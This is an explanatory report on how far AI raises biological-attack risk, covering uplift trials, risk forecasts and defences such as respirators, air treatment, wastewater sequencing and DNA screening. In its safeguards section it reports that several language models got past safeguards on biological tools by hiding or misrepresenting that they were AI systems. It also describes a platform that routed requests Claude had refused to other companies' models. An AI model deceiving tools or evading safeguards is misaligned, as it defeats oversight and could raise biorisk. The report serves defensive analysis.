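Expert scores were available for four of the problem sets, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, in which people work out what went wrong in virology experiments, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for beginners without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favour the beginners. AI models working alone often did better than beginners using them. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

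Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things. The computer tasks depended mostly on knowing or finding the answer, which AI does very well. In the laboratory, people without AI had eight weeks to find the same information, and everyone still had to carry out long procedures and notice their own mistakes. One of Zhang and colleagues' results supports this explanation. On a long virology problem, beginners scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, so AI gave no advantage. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this removed the need to search for it, a step where AI might have helped. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is only suggestive.

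*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that judging confidently whether AI raises biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. High scores on biology tests alone provide neither. Sceptics usually argue that beginners can't make weapons because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by working alongside experts. Moulange thinks the Virology Capabilities Test has weakened this argument, because it covers much of that know-how and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45% on it in early 2025, twice the score of virologists answering questions in their own specialties. Moulange accepts that a written test cannot measure manual skill.

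The laboratory trial did measure it, and its results don't fully support either position. AI did little to help beginners complete the whole process, as sceptics would expect. But cell culture, which experts had thought especially dependent on tacit knowledge, was much easier than they expected, even for people without AI.

### Newer models, trained people and agents

Neither experiment tested models newer than those of summer 2025, people with biological training, or AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Later evidence only partly fills these gaps.

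Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helps beginners more than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help. The trial provides little evidence either way, because it involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

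AI agents have done well on tasks that combine biology with software. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three such tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. When the robot ran code written by one of OpenAI's smaller models, it assembled DNA correctly. The agents did best where published methods existed and worse where the task called for new reasoning. A lack of manual skill held back beginners in the laboratory trial, and an agent that can direct a robot could reduce the need for that skill. Someone would still have to obtain the materials and equipment.

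Moulange expects people with mid-level skills to gain most from AI help. A beginner will probably fail even with help, while the largest state programmes could already make pandemic viruses in the 1980s. A trained biologist or a small group of them may be close enough to success for advice to make the difference. Moulange compares this to programming, where AI coding tools help software engineers more than people who have never written code. What counts as mid-level depends on the task, and for one as hard as making a mirror bacterium, only a state programme or a leading academic laboratory might be close enough to benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, also suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

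Company tests on trained biologists support the same conclusion. Moulange notes that in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model improved the performance of people with PhD-level training by almost enough to reach the company's threshold for concern. In a 2026 trial of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, such people averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although even their best plan was not fully workable. These trials assessed written plans, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists. Evidence about practical work is therefore weakest for the group that may gain most from AI. Moulange suspects that companies have concentrated on beginners partly because undergraduates are easier and cheaper to recruit.

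Specialised AI can also design organisms. In September 2025, scientists reported using Evo 2, a model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text, to design viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked in the laboratory, and some performed better than the best natural ones. The most unusual differed by about 7% from any known virus. These viruses do not infect people, and going from them to a human pandemic virus would be a large step. Moulange worries that the method might eventually produce pathogens worse than any in nature, which would give even a state programme something new. However, the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that other experts regarded the advances of early 2026 as continued refinement rather than a fundamental shift.

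### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some direct evidence of who wants to use AI for dangerous biology, which experiments cannot show. It describes five cases in which researchers used Anthropic's Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before.

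In the first case, a platform gave scientists covert access to American AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. One user wanted help with a grant application for experiments at a military institute to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, and the platform's developer arranged for other companies' models to handle requests that Claude refused. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical.

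In the third case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. The filters let most of that work through too, because Anthropic had designed them to stop beginners from making known weapons.

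Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It says the cases are evidence of persistent attempts by state-linked researchers to get around its controls for work with both peaceful and military uses, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's report before publication, called the examples "chilling".

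Anthropic's five cases show that some trained scientists with laboratories want AI help enough to evade controls to get it. Neither of the experiments on beginners included such people. The cases don't show how common this kind of work is, because Anthropic picked them as notable and sees only what passes through its own models. AI could also raise the risk without anyone planning an attack, because faster research on dangerous viruses creates more opportunities for accidents.

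### What forecasters expect

Since nobody can observe the yearly risk of a rare attack, researchers have asked people to estimate it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

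In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. In that second case, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

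Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey would now put the risk at 1.5% a year. A second survey suggests this is too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

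Parry and colleagues also asked the group to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the central tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters came closest, with 16%. When 65 of the participants answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median risk estimate fell to 0.2%.

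The people in these surveys underestimated how soon AI would excel at written tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Sceptical scientists can fairly cite the overestimate, since it means that even specialists exaggerated the practical danger. The underestimate is a reason not to assume that the laboratory result will hold for newer models.

The second survey also shows how much another trial could change the estimates. The median risk estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, and to 1.3% if half of all participants succeeded. The estimated risk rises more slowly than the success rate, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. The group expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

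GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, using a model based on past attacks, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. The chance rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The laboratory trial found no sign that mid-2025 models had an effect of that size, but it was too small to rule one out, and most of its participants were still students.

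Other experts are more worried. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed over 100 specialists in national security. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will increase it within two to three years. The result shows how widespread the concern is, but it can't be used to estimate *r*, because the question combined the present with the near future and didn't ask for a probability. Moulange estimates a 1–2% chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 and says that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts arrived at about the same figure. Those experts' estimates reach that range only when they assume that AI gains particular abilities.

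### A range for the yearly risk

| Event | Yearly risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Natural epidemic as deadly as COVID-19 | 2–3% | Center for Global Development's simulations |
| Outbreak caused by people, with at least 100,000 deaths | 0.2–0.3% | Medians of the two surveys |
| The same, if AI gives much more practical help | 0.7–1.5% | Conditional forecasts in the two surveys |
| The same, with much more help and strong safeguards | 0.4% | Williams and colleagues' survey |
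| Catastrophe that threatens human survival | 0.02–0.06% | Snyder-Beattie's lifetime estimate, spread over 50 years |

For outbreaks that people cause, 0.2–1.5% a year is a reasonable range to plan with, although estimates vary more widely than that. In the second survey's first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The figures also leave out attacks by an AI itself, which would add to the risk.

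The programme in the last section takes two years, then halves the risk for the three years before AGI. With this range, it would avert 0.3–2.25 percentage points of the risk of a large outbreak caused by people. If it worked equally well against natural pandemics, it would avert another 3–4.5 points of the risk of one as deadly as COVID-19. For catastrophes that threaten human survival, it would avert only 0.03–0.09 points. If half the lifetime risk in Snyder-Beattie's estimate fell within the next ten years, the yearly risk of such a catastrophe would be 0.05–0.15%, and the programme would avert 0.075–0.225 points.

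The best estimate within the range depends mostly on how much practical help current models give people who already have some training. A laboratory trial with such people and late-2026 models would help answer this more than another survey would. Safeguards matter nearly as much, since they removed most of the added risk in the first survey's estimates. The 0.4% figure assumes that safeguards work across the industry, but one company's filters achieve less if users can take a refused request to another company's model, or download a model and remove its safeguards. The estimate also depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic, and the best evidence on that is secret.

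## Which defences could be ready in time

The "four pillars" plan aims to put broad defences in place before AI makes biological attacks much easier. It comes from Snyder-Beattie's programme at Coefficient Giving, a large funder then called Open Philanthropy. The pillars are protective equipment, protected buildings, detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three mainly allow time for medical countermeasures, which Snyder-Beattie thinks people would eventually need to escape a very bad pandemic.

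In August 2025, Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a crash programme could put the plan in place in about two and a half years. On that estimate, a programme that began now would finish in mid-2029. The team thinks the plan would at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes. Assume that AGI arrives in five years and that the yearly risk of a catastrophe that threatens human survival is 0.02–0.06%. Halving that risk for the last two and a half years before AGI would reduce the total risk by 0.025–0.075 percentage points.

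The lead time, the halving and most of the plan's other figures are estimates by Snyder-Beattie, who was recruiting people to carry out the plan. He admitted that much of it worked in theory but still needed testing.

### Masks for people who have to go out

The first pillar is a stockpile of elastomeric respirators, reusable masks with flexible bodies and replaceable filters. Snyder-Beattie showed 80,000 Hours a silicone one that filters out about 99% of particles, reducing exposure about 100-fold. It has no exhalation valve, so it also filters the air the wearer breathes out. If an infected person and someone nearby both wear one, exposure falls by about 100 × 100, or 10,000-fold, which Snyder-Beattie believes is enough to stop even measles.

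The filters last six months of use. Current testing suggests the mask keeps for 20 years in storage, though Snyder-Beattie would like more tests. A machine can mould the body in one piece, so nobody has to assemble it.

The interviewer, Wiblin, had paid about $50 for such a mask. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that cheaper silicone, a simpler design and larger orders can reduce the cost to $10, and hopes for $5. At $10 each, masks for 30 million essential workers in the United States would cost $300 million, and masks for all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion. Snyder-Beattie's figure of $50 million to cover Norway is also based on a price of about $10. At $50 each, covering Norway would cost nearer $280 million.

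A $10 mask that lasts 20 years costs 50 cents per person per year. If the masks are ready in two years and AGI makes them unnecessary in five, they are useful for only three years and cost about $3.30 per person per year. That is still cheap, but a donor who expects AGI soon should pay more for fast delivery than for a long shelf life. A partial stockpile also protects people, because the first masks can go to the workers who keep power, water and food supplies running.

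The main weakness is that people take masks off. Suppose a respirator cuts exposure 100-fold, and someone wears it for 90% of the time they spend near infectious people. Their average exposure is then 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9% of what it would be without a mask. That is about ninefold protection, and a perfect filter would raise it only to tenfold.

The effect on an outbreak can be worse, because people often take their masks off together, for example at meals. Suppose each case would infect 15 other people if nobody wore a mask, which is roughly as contagious as measles. If masks stopped nearly all transmission during 90% of contacts and none during the rest, each case would infect 1.5 people, and the outbreak would keep growing. At 95%, each case would infect 0.75 people, and the outbreak would shrink.

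Fit is another uncertainty. Snyder-Beattie says the mask fits 90% of faces at the first attempt, without the fit testing that health workers need for disposable N95 masks. But beards break the seal, and the team did not yet know how well the masks would fit after eight or ten hours. Health workers also dislike these respirators because they look frightening, make it harder to talk and collect moisture inside.

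Snyder-Beattie expects people to take more care in a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie points out that countries such as South Korea contained SARS, which killed a much larger share of the people it infected than COVID-19 did. Fear would help less if a disease took months or years to cause symptoms, because nobody would know when to start wearing a mask.

### Clean air indoors

People have to eat and sleep without a mask, so the second pillar is to make the air in buildings safer. For an emergency in the next few years, Snyder-Beattie favours glycol vapour, which seems to kill microbes by damaging their membranes and drying them out. Theatrical fog already contains propylene glycol, and natural gas processors already use triethylene glycol. The vapour works at concentrations too low to see.

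In studies from the 1940s, some in military barracks, glycol vapour reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that this is close to the best case. In a real building, airflow carries the vapour away, so a 30-fold reduction is more realistic. The United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space and many homes around the clock. Someone would still have to work out how to redirect the supply in an emergency, and Snyder-Beattie wants more research on long-term exposure.

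Air treatment could help stop an outbreak even if it worked much less well than that. In the measles-like example, each case infected 1.5 people during the tenth of contacts that were unmasked. A 30-fold reduction would bring that down to 0.05, and even a threefold reduction would bring it down to 0.5, enough to make the outbreak shrink. The benefit may be smaller for people sitting close together, who can breathe in each other's air before the vapour has time to act.

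If a pathogen is common in the air outdoors, the building also has to keep it out. A fan can push outside air in through a filter. This raises the indoor pressure slightly, so air leaks out through cracks rather than in. Laboratories keep mice with no immune system alive using plastic barriers, air filters and careful handling. According to Snyder-Beattie, about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter. There would not be enough filters, so the team has considered improvising them from the fibreglass in household insulation.

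Nobody had tested this in real houses. The team wants a small group to spend two years testing vapours, filters and improvised methods, and then publish an emergency guide. Donors would pay mainly for research, since the plan relies on chemicals, fans and insulation that people already have. The guide would also keep indefinitely, unlike a stock of masks. The plan's weakness is that millions of people would have to follow the guide correctly, under great stress and with whatever equipment they owned.

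Germicidal ultraviolet light, which disinfects air and surfaces, suits longer timelines. The lamps are expensive and rare, and Snyder-Beattie would like more studies of them but does not think they could be everywhere within two years. But once installed, they could run all the time, so unlike stored masks, they could slow an outbreak that nobody had noticed.

### Finding an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients turn up with symptoms that standard tests cannot explain. This can work quickly. For example, scientists sequenced the virus that causes COVID-19 within two weeks of the first cluster of cases in Wuhan. But this method works badly if the symptoms look like flu, or if people feel well for a long time after infection. HIV typically takes eight to ten years to cause symptoms, and it spread for decades before anyone identified it.

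*Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats COVID-19 as a stress test of disease monitoring. It concludes that detection is still too reactive and that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

The third pillar adds metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular microbes. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a Coefficient Giving grantee, samples wastewater at more than 20 sites across the United States. In one Missouri city, it found about as much influenza C as influenza A, although people had thought influenza C too rare to be worth testing for. So the method can find viruses that ordinary testing misses, but this result doesn't show how early it would find a new one.

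Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that by the end of 2025 the project should be able to detect a virus before it had infected 1% of a population. In the United States, that could still mean more than three million infections. Detection at 0.1% would require roughly ten times as much sequencing. An outbreak doubles 3.3 times as it grows from 0.1% to 1%, so the extra sequencing would give about ten more days of warning if the outbreak doubles every three days, and more than three more months if it doubles every month. Wastewater sequencing is therefore most useful against slow or silent outbreaks, and Snyder-Beattie does not expect it to contain a fast one.

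How well the method works still depends partly on the pathogen. Samples contain so much bacterial and human DNA that technicians filter much of it out, and they could miss a dangerous bacterium that resembled a common one. An attacker might also design a virus whose genetic sequence looked unfamiliar. The network is already running, so more money could improve it within months, but its protection ends when the sampling stops. An early warning saves few lives unless people already have masks or other defences ready.

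### Vaccines and drugs

The fourth pillar is the hardest to fit into a short timeline. COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and an international effort aims to cut that to 100 days for a new vaccine. Snyder-Beattie notes that the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. Even a 100-day vaccine would arrive too late for a wave that fast, unless masks and clean air slowed it first.

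A government can buy vaccines in advance, but only against pathogens it has thought of. An attacker may choose a different pathogen, or design one to evade the vaccine, as Soviet scientists tried to do. The messenger RNA technology behind some of the fastest COVID-19 vaccines will not work against every pathogen. Bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses, and some viruses are difficult too, as 40 years of work on an HIV vaccine has shown.

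In the long run, Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about drugs, because of what the team calls the "wrench hypothesis". Anything that replicates must take in nutrients and run delicate molecular machinery, so some molecule should be able to jam that machinery, as antibiotics do in bacteria. The defender can study the pathogen before choosing a molecule, and can use several at once. An attacker can also find new molecules that poison people, but poisons do not replicate and are hard to deliver to everyone.

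Future AI might use a new pathogen's genetic sequence to design many candidate drugs, then discard those that would harm people or be slow to manufacture. Snyder-Beattie calls this science fiction for now and does not expect it within two and a half years. The crash programme can deliver masks, safer buildings and better detection, but vaccines and drugs may still take nearly as long as they do today.

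### Can an expensive defence beat a cheap attack?

People usually describe biology as favouring the attacker, and the costs seem to support this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a researcher later recreated a related virus, horsepox, for about $100,000. On those figures, the defence costs 10,000 times as much as the attack. Even if evading controls and acquiring expertise made the attack ten times as expensive, the defence would still cost 1,000 times as much.

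Respirators do no better on this measure. Buying them for every American would cost $3.4 billion, or 3,400 times as much as a $1 million attack. But one purchase works against many different attacks. If an attacker could choose among ten airborne pathogens, the defender would need ten vaccine stockpiles, at $10 billion or more, but only one stockpile of respirators.

The cost ratio also doesn't show whether any amount of spending would make a defence work. Snyder-Beattie points out that for much of the nuclear age, almost no amount of spending could have stopped a missile attack. Pathogens, however, are too small to carry much protection. They cannot cross walls or good filters, and heat, ultraviolet light and many chemicals destroy them.

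Snyder-Beattie illustrates this with two thought experiments. If an attacker and a defender can each release something into a box with one person inside, the attacker probably wins. If ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first person, the defender can put up walls and save most of the others. The real world is more like the second case, because people are spread out and an attacker relies on the disease spreading between them.

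Others reach the opposite conclusion. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about work at RAND, a US policy research organisation, reports that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage, because a single pathogen that slips through could cause a global catastrophe. Defenders' one advantage is better access to tools and knowledge, which may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, add that AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders, because physical infrastructure improves more slowly than computing.

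These views are compatible. Attackers have the advantage in starting an outbreak, because they need to succeed only once, but defenders can have the advantage in limiting how many people it kills. To gain that advantage, defenders have to pay for supplies before the outbreak, because masks that arrive a year after the pathogen are of little use.

### What else could break the defence

Masks stop a pathogen from reaching people's lungs, but to keep a society running, someone also has to decide which workers are essential, and there may be more of them than planners expect. Snyder-Beattie notes that some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries. A country that protected only its own workers might be unable to make the vaccine it needed.

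Food is less of a weakness than it seems, at least in the United States. Snyder-Beattie's team estimated that if every crop died at the worst point in the year and could never grow again, food already in the American supply chain, including animal feed, would last about 18 months. After that, the country could in principle live on edible bacteria grown on natural gas, a process that companies already use to make fish feed. This would take about 15% of US gas production, 6% of its electricity and perhaps $500 billion of new factories. Wiblin doubted that anyone would build the factories fast enough. Many European countries have only about six months of food, and poorer countries may have neither the stocks nor the gas.

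Infection through the environment, as with mirror bacteria, is harder to defend against. The pathogen would still enter mainly through the lungs, because their surface is about 10,000 times as large as that of the eyes. Goggles for the eyes are also easier to improvise than respirators. Snyder-Beattie sees a decent chance that a 100-fold reduction in exposure would keep people alive, but nobody knows how much of the pathogen the air would contain. People might need improvised devices that blow filtered air into their masks, and they would certainly need safe buildings, which are the least tested part of the plan.

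The plan also assumes that someone stops the attacker after the first release, so that new pathogens do not keep arriving, and that the rest of the infrastructure still works. Either assumption could fail. The Soviet Union planned to use biological weapons after a nuclear strike, and Snyder-Beattie accepts that the plan could not cope with both attacks, although masks already in people's homes would still help. The claim that the plan would at least halve the risk is therefore most plausible for an airborne disease that passes between people, and least plausible for an environmental pathogen or a pandemic during a war.

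### Stopping an attack before it starts

In 2025, Snyder-Beattie's programme was spending most of its budget on prevention rather than on the four pillars. One preventive measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA. IFP, a think tank in Washington, explains that an order shows what someone wants to buy and who they are, so a supplier can refuse a dangerous order and report a suspicious customer.

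The Belfer Center reports that US rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, so an attacker can look for a weak one. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, calls for layers of defence before AI makes biological weapons much easier to develop. Guerra proposes a mandatory system in which suppliers would check that customers are legitimate researchers, record every order and compare it with a list of dangerous sequences. The same rules would cover sales of machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. In June 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening, and similar federal legislation now exists in draft.

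Lists of dangerous sequences may not work for long. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that a fixed list is not enough once people can easily design new organisms. Researchers have already used AI to design proteins that screening software did not reliably catch, though they then helped to close the gap. Better software would predict what a sequence does instead of looking for a match. Checks on customers do not depend on the sequence, so they should stay useful for longer.

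Limits on data would make it harder to train dangerous models. Models that design viruses learn from collections of viral sequences, some of which also record how easily each virus spreads or how deadly it is. Guerra, interviewed in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), suggested tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the most easily misused data. Even so, restrictions may slow research on vaccines and drugs. They also work best for unpublished data, because nobody can recall the copies of a public dataset.

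AI companies already use filters, and developers could also build safeguards into specialised biological software. However, *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found these safeguards ineffective against today's AI agents. Several leading language models got past them by hiding or misrepresenting that they were AI systems.

In Williams and colleagues' survey, mandatory screening and well-protected models lowered the median expert's estimate of the risk from 1.25% a year to 0.4%. This reduction of about two thirds would be larger than the halving that Snyder-Beattie's team claims for the four pillars, and many of the measures cost little. If a defence such as masks halved the remaining risk, it would avert 0.2 percentage points a year if the preventive measures worked and 0.625 if they failed, so masks are worth more to a donor who is less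 confident that screening and model safeguards will last.

### RAND's nine strategies

In August 2026, RAND published a report, with Guerra as lead author, that combines nine strategies against AI-assisted biological attacks. According to Owens, the strategies aim to limit access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. The report covers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, and focuses on preventing a release rather than coping with one.

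ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains why RAND wants several layers of safeguards. RAND's team considered six kinds of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose science nearly matches that of the United States. Limits on information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can mostly get around them. A state is easier to deter because it has more to lose, while threats may have little effect on an ideologically driven group.

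One of RAND's proposals is to pool warning signs. An AI company might see an odd series of questions, a DNA supplier might see an unusual order, and a government agency might see a suspicious purchase. None of these would mean much alone, but together they might reveal a plan.

RAND also counts preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent. An attacker has less reason to start an outbreak if a country can find and contain it quickly, which is called deterrence by denial. Guerra argues that this works only if governments show what they can do, for example by responding fast to natural outbreaks anywhere in the world. A hidden stockpile of masks could save as many lives after an attack as a public one, but it wouldn't discourage the attack. Methods that trace an engineered virus to its maker would add the threat of punishment.

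Of the four kinds of strategy, open models and tools most weaken limits on information, because no company can see or filter what people ask a model they have downloaded. Pooling warning signs also becomes less useful, since part of the evidence disappears. Screening of materials loses some of its value as design tools improve, and Guerra notes that some attackers do not need commercial suppliers. Deterrence by denial depends least on who has which model. The spread of open tools therefore does the most damage to defences against lone attackers, whom threats are least likely to stop.

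According to ScholarPeer, the hardest strategies would take more than four years to build, and several are weaker if the United States acts alone. If AGI arrives in five years, a defence that took that long would be in place for less than a year beforehand. Screening depends especially on other countries, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. A mask stockpile depends on them less, since it protects the people who have the masks whatever other governments do.

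### Sorting the work by lead time

AI is more likely to speed up design and analysis than manufacturing or construction. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, developing new vaccines and drugs, and tracing the source of an attack. These tasks all depend heavily on data. A donor might therefore buy masks early and leave some of the drug design to later AI.

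The lead times in the table are judgments that assume adequate money and staff. The longer ones are based on Snyder-Beattie's view that ultraviolet lamps could not be installed everywhere within two years and that drug design on demand would take more than two and a half years.

| Work | Lead time | Depends on the pathogen? | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpile | Within 3 years; first masks sooner | No, if it infects through the lungs | Mask design and delivery planning, but not much of the moulding |
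| Tested guide to vapours and air filters | Within 3 years | Hardly | Analysis of tests, and advice for each home |
| Wider wastewater sequencing | Within 3 years; longer for much earlier warning | Partly; best for viruses | Spotting unfamiliar sequences |
| Mandatory DNA screening | Within 3 years if legislators act | Sequence lists do; customer checks do not | Predicting what a new sequence does |
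| Limits on new hazardous data | Within 3 years for a national scheme; longer for a global one | Partly; someone must decide which data are hazardous | Sorting data by risk |
| Ultraviolet light in most shared buildings | 5–10 years | Hardly | Lamp design, but little of the installation |
| Vaccine for a new pathogen | 100 days (the target) to a year after an outbreak begins | Yes | Design, and some of the testing |
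| Drug design on demand for any new pathogen | 5–10 years or more | The method does not; each drug does | Most of the design, but less of the trials and production |

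## Whether an aligned AGI would end biological threats

A defence that won't be ready before AGI is worth funding only if people still need it afterwards. People who would leave biosecurity to later AI assume that an aligned AGI would quickly make such a defence unnecessary. Whether they are right depends on what AGI could do about pathogens and how long its solutions would take to reach people.

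### The best case

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to do research in biology, makes the most detailed optimistic case. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50–100 years of biological and medical progress into 5–10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The copies would do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them.

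Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once, and Amodei guesses that it could make them at least ten times as often.

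With progress on that scale, AI could design vaccines and drugs as soon as it had a new pathogen's genetic sequence. It could also search wastewater data, hospital records and DNA orders for signs of an attack. Even *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* accepts that an aligned superintelligence could stop an extinction-level pathogen, either with advanced countermeasures or by shutting down dangerous research.

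AI already speeds up parts of biology. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence and estimated that AI available at the time could roughly double the speed of research. For example, one company found a candidate drug for a lung disease in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. Some single tasks sped up far more. One AI system took about eight hours to complete computer-based research projects that normally take 7–14 weeks, and an automated chemistry laboratory ran experiments about 40 times as fast as people working by hand.

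Even on Amodei's forecast, AGI would not end biological threats immediately, because his 5–10 year period begins only when AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI arrives in five years, the yearly risk is 0.5%, and AI needs another five years to end the threat. A defence that halves the risk and is ready in two years would then avert 2 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.75 if the threat ended as soon as AGI arrived. A defence that takes six years would avert 1 point instead of none. Five years may be too long, since people would want protection from pandemics urgently and it might come early in Amodei's period, but his forecast doesn't support assuming no delay.

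### From a design to a protected population

Hebenstreit and colleagues use a simple formula to estimate how much AI could shorten a research project:

research time = (time that AI can compress ÷ speed-up) + time that it cannot compress

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. If future AI made the thinking and writing 100 times as fast and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project would take 3.6 months. Even infinitely fast AI could save only another 0.6 months, because the three months of waiting would remain. If AI sped up only the thinking and writing, the project would still take about a year.

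Eight senior biomedical researchers thought these speed-ups too optimistic for much of the work. Seven of the eight said this about running experiments, and all seven who answered about designing experiments said the same. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample is small, and experts may underestimate how well AI will eventually design experiments. Their doubts about running experiments are harder to dismiss because some concern physical limits. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina also expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026).

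Research is also only the first step in bringing a vaccine into use. The table shows the development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, one of the fastest in history, from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, to 18 December, when the United States authorised the vaccine.

| Stage | Days | What more intelligence could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence to vaccine design | 2 | Almost nothing here, but perhaps years for a harder pathogen |
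| Design to first injection | 63 | Planning and some laboratory tests; less of the production and animal work |
| First injection to start of the large trial | 133 | Analysis, paperwork and recruitment, but not the gap between doses |
| Start of the large trial to first results | 112 | Recruitment and choice of sites, but not the wait for infections |
| Results to authorisation | 32 | Review of the data, but not the schedule that the rules set |

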